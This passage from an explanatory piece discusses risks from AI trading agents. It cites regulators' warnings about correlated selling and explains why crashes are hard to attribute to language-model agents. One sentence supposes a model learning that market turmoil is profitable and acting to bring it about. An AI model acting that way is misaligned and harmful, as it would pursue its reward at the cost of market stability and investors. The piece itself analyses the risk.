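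In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models or data could take similar positions and then sell together under stress. It also raised the possibility that a model might learn that turmoil is profitable and act in ways that make it more likely. Such an agent would gain from the loss of liquidity, whereas a fisherman in the game always does better over the year if the lake survives.

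The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the financial authorities of the major economies, listed correlated trading among the main risks of AI in November 2024. Its October 2025 report on monitoring those risks found that most authorities were at an early stage and lacked comparable data. Neither that report nor the Bank's 2025 assessment traced a market crash to language-model agents.

A lack of market falls attributed to language-model agents would be weak evidence that the agents are harmless. An exchange's records show who placed an order and when, but not whether a language model suggested it. To attribute a sudden fall to agents, investigators would need to know which firms used them, which models and signals the agents shared, and how much of the selling they did. Investigators would also have to rule out the simpler explanation that people and ordinary programs sold because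 of the same bad news.
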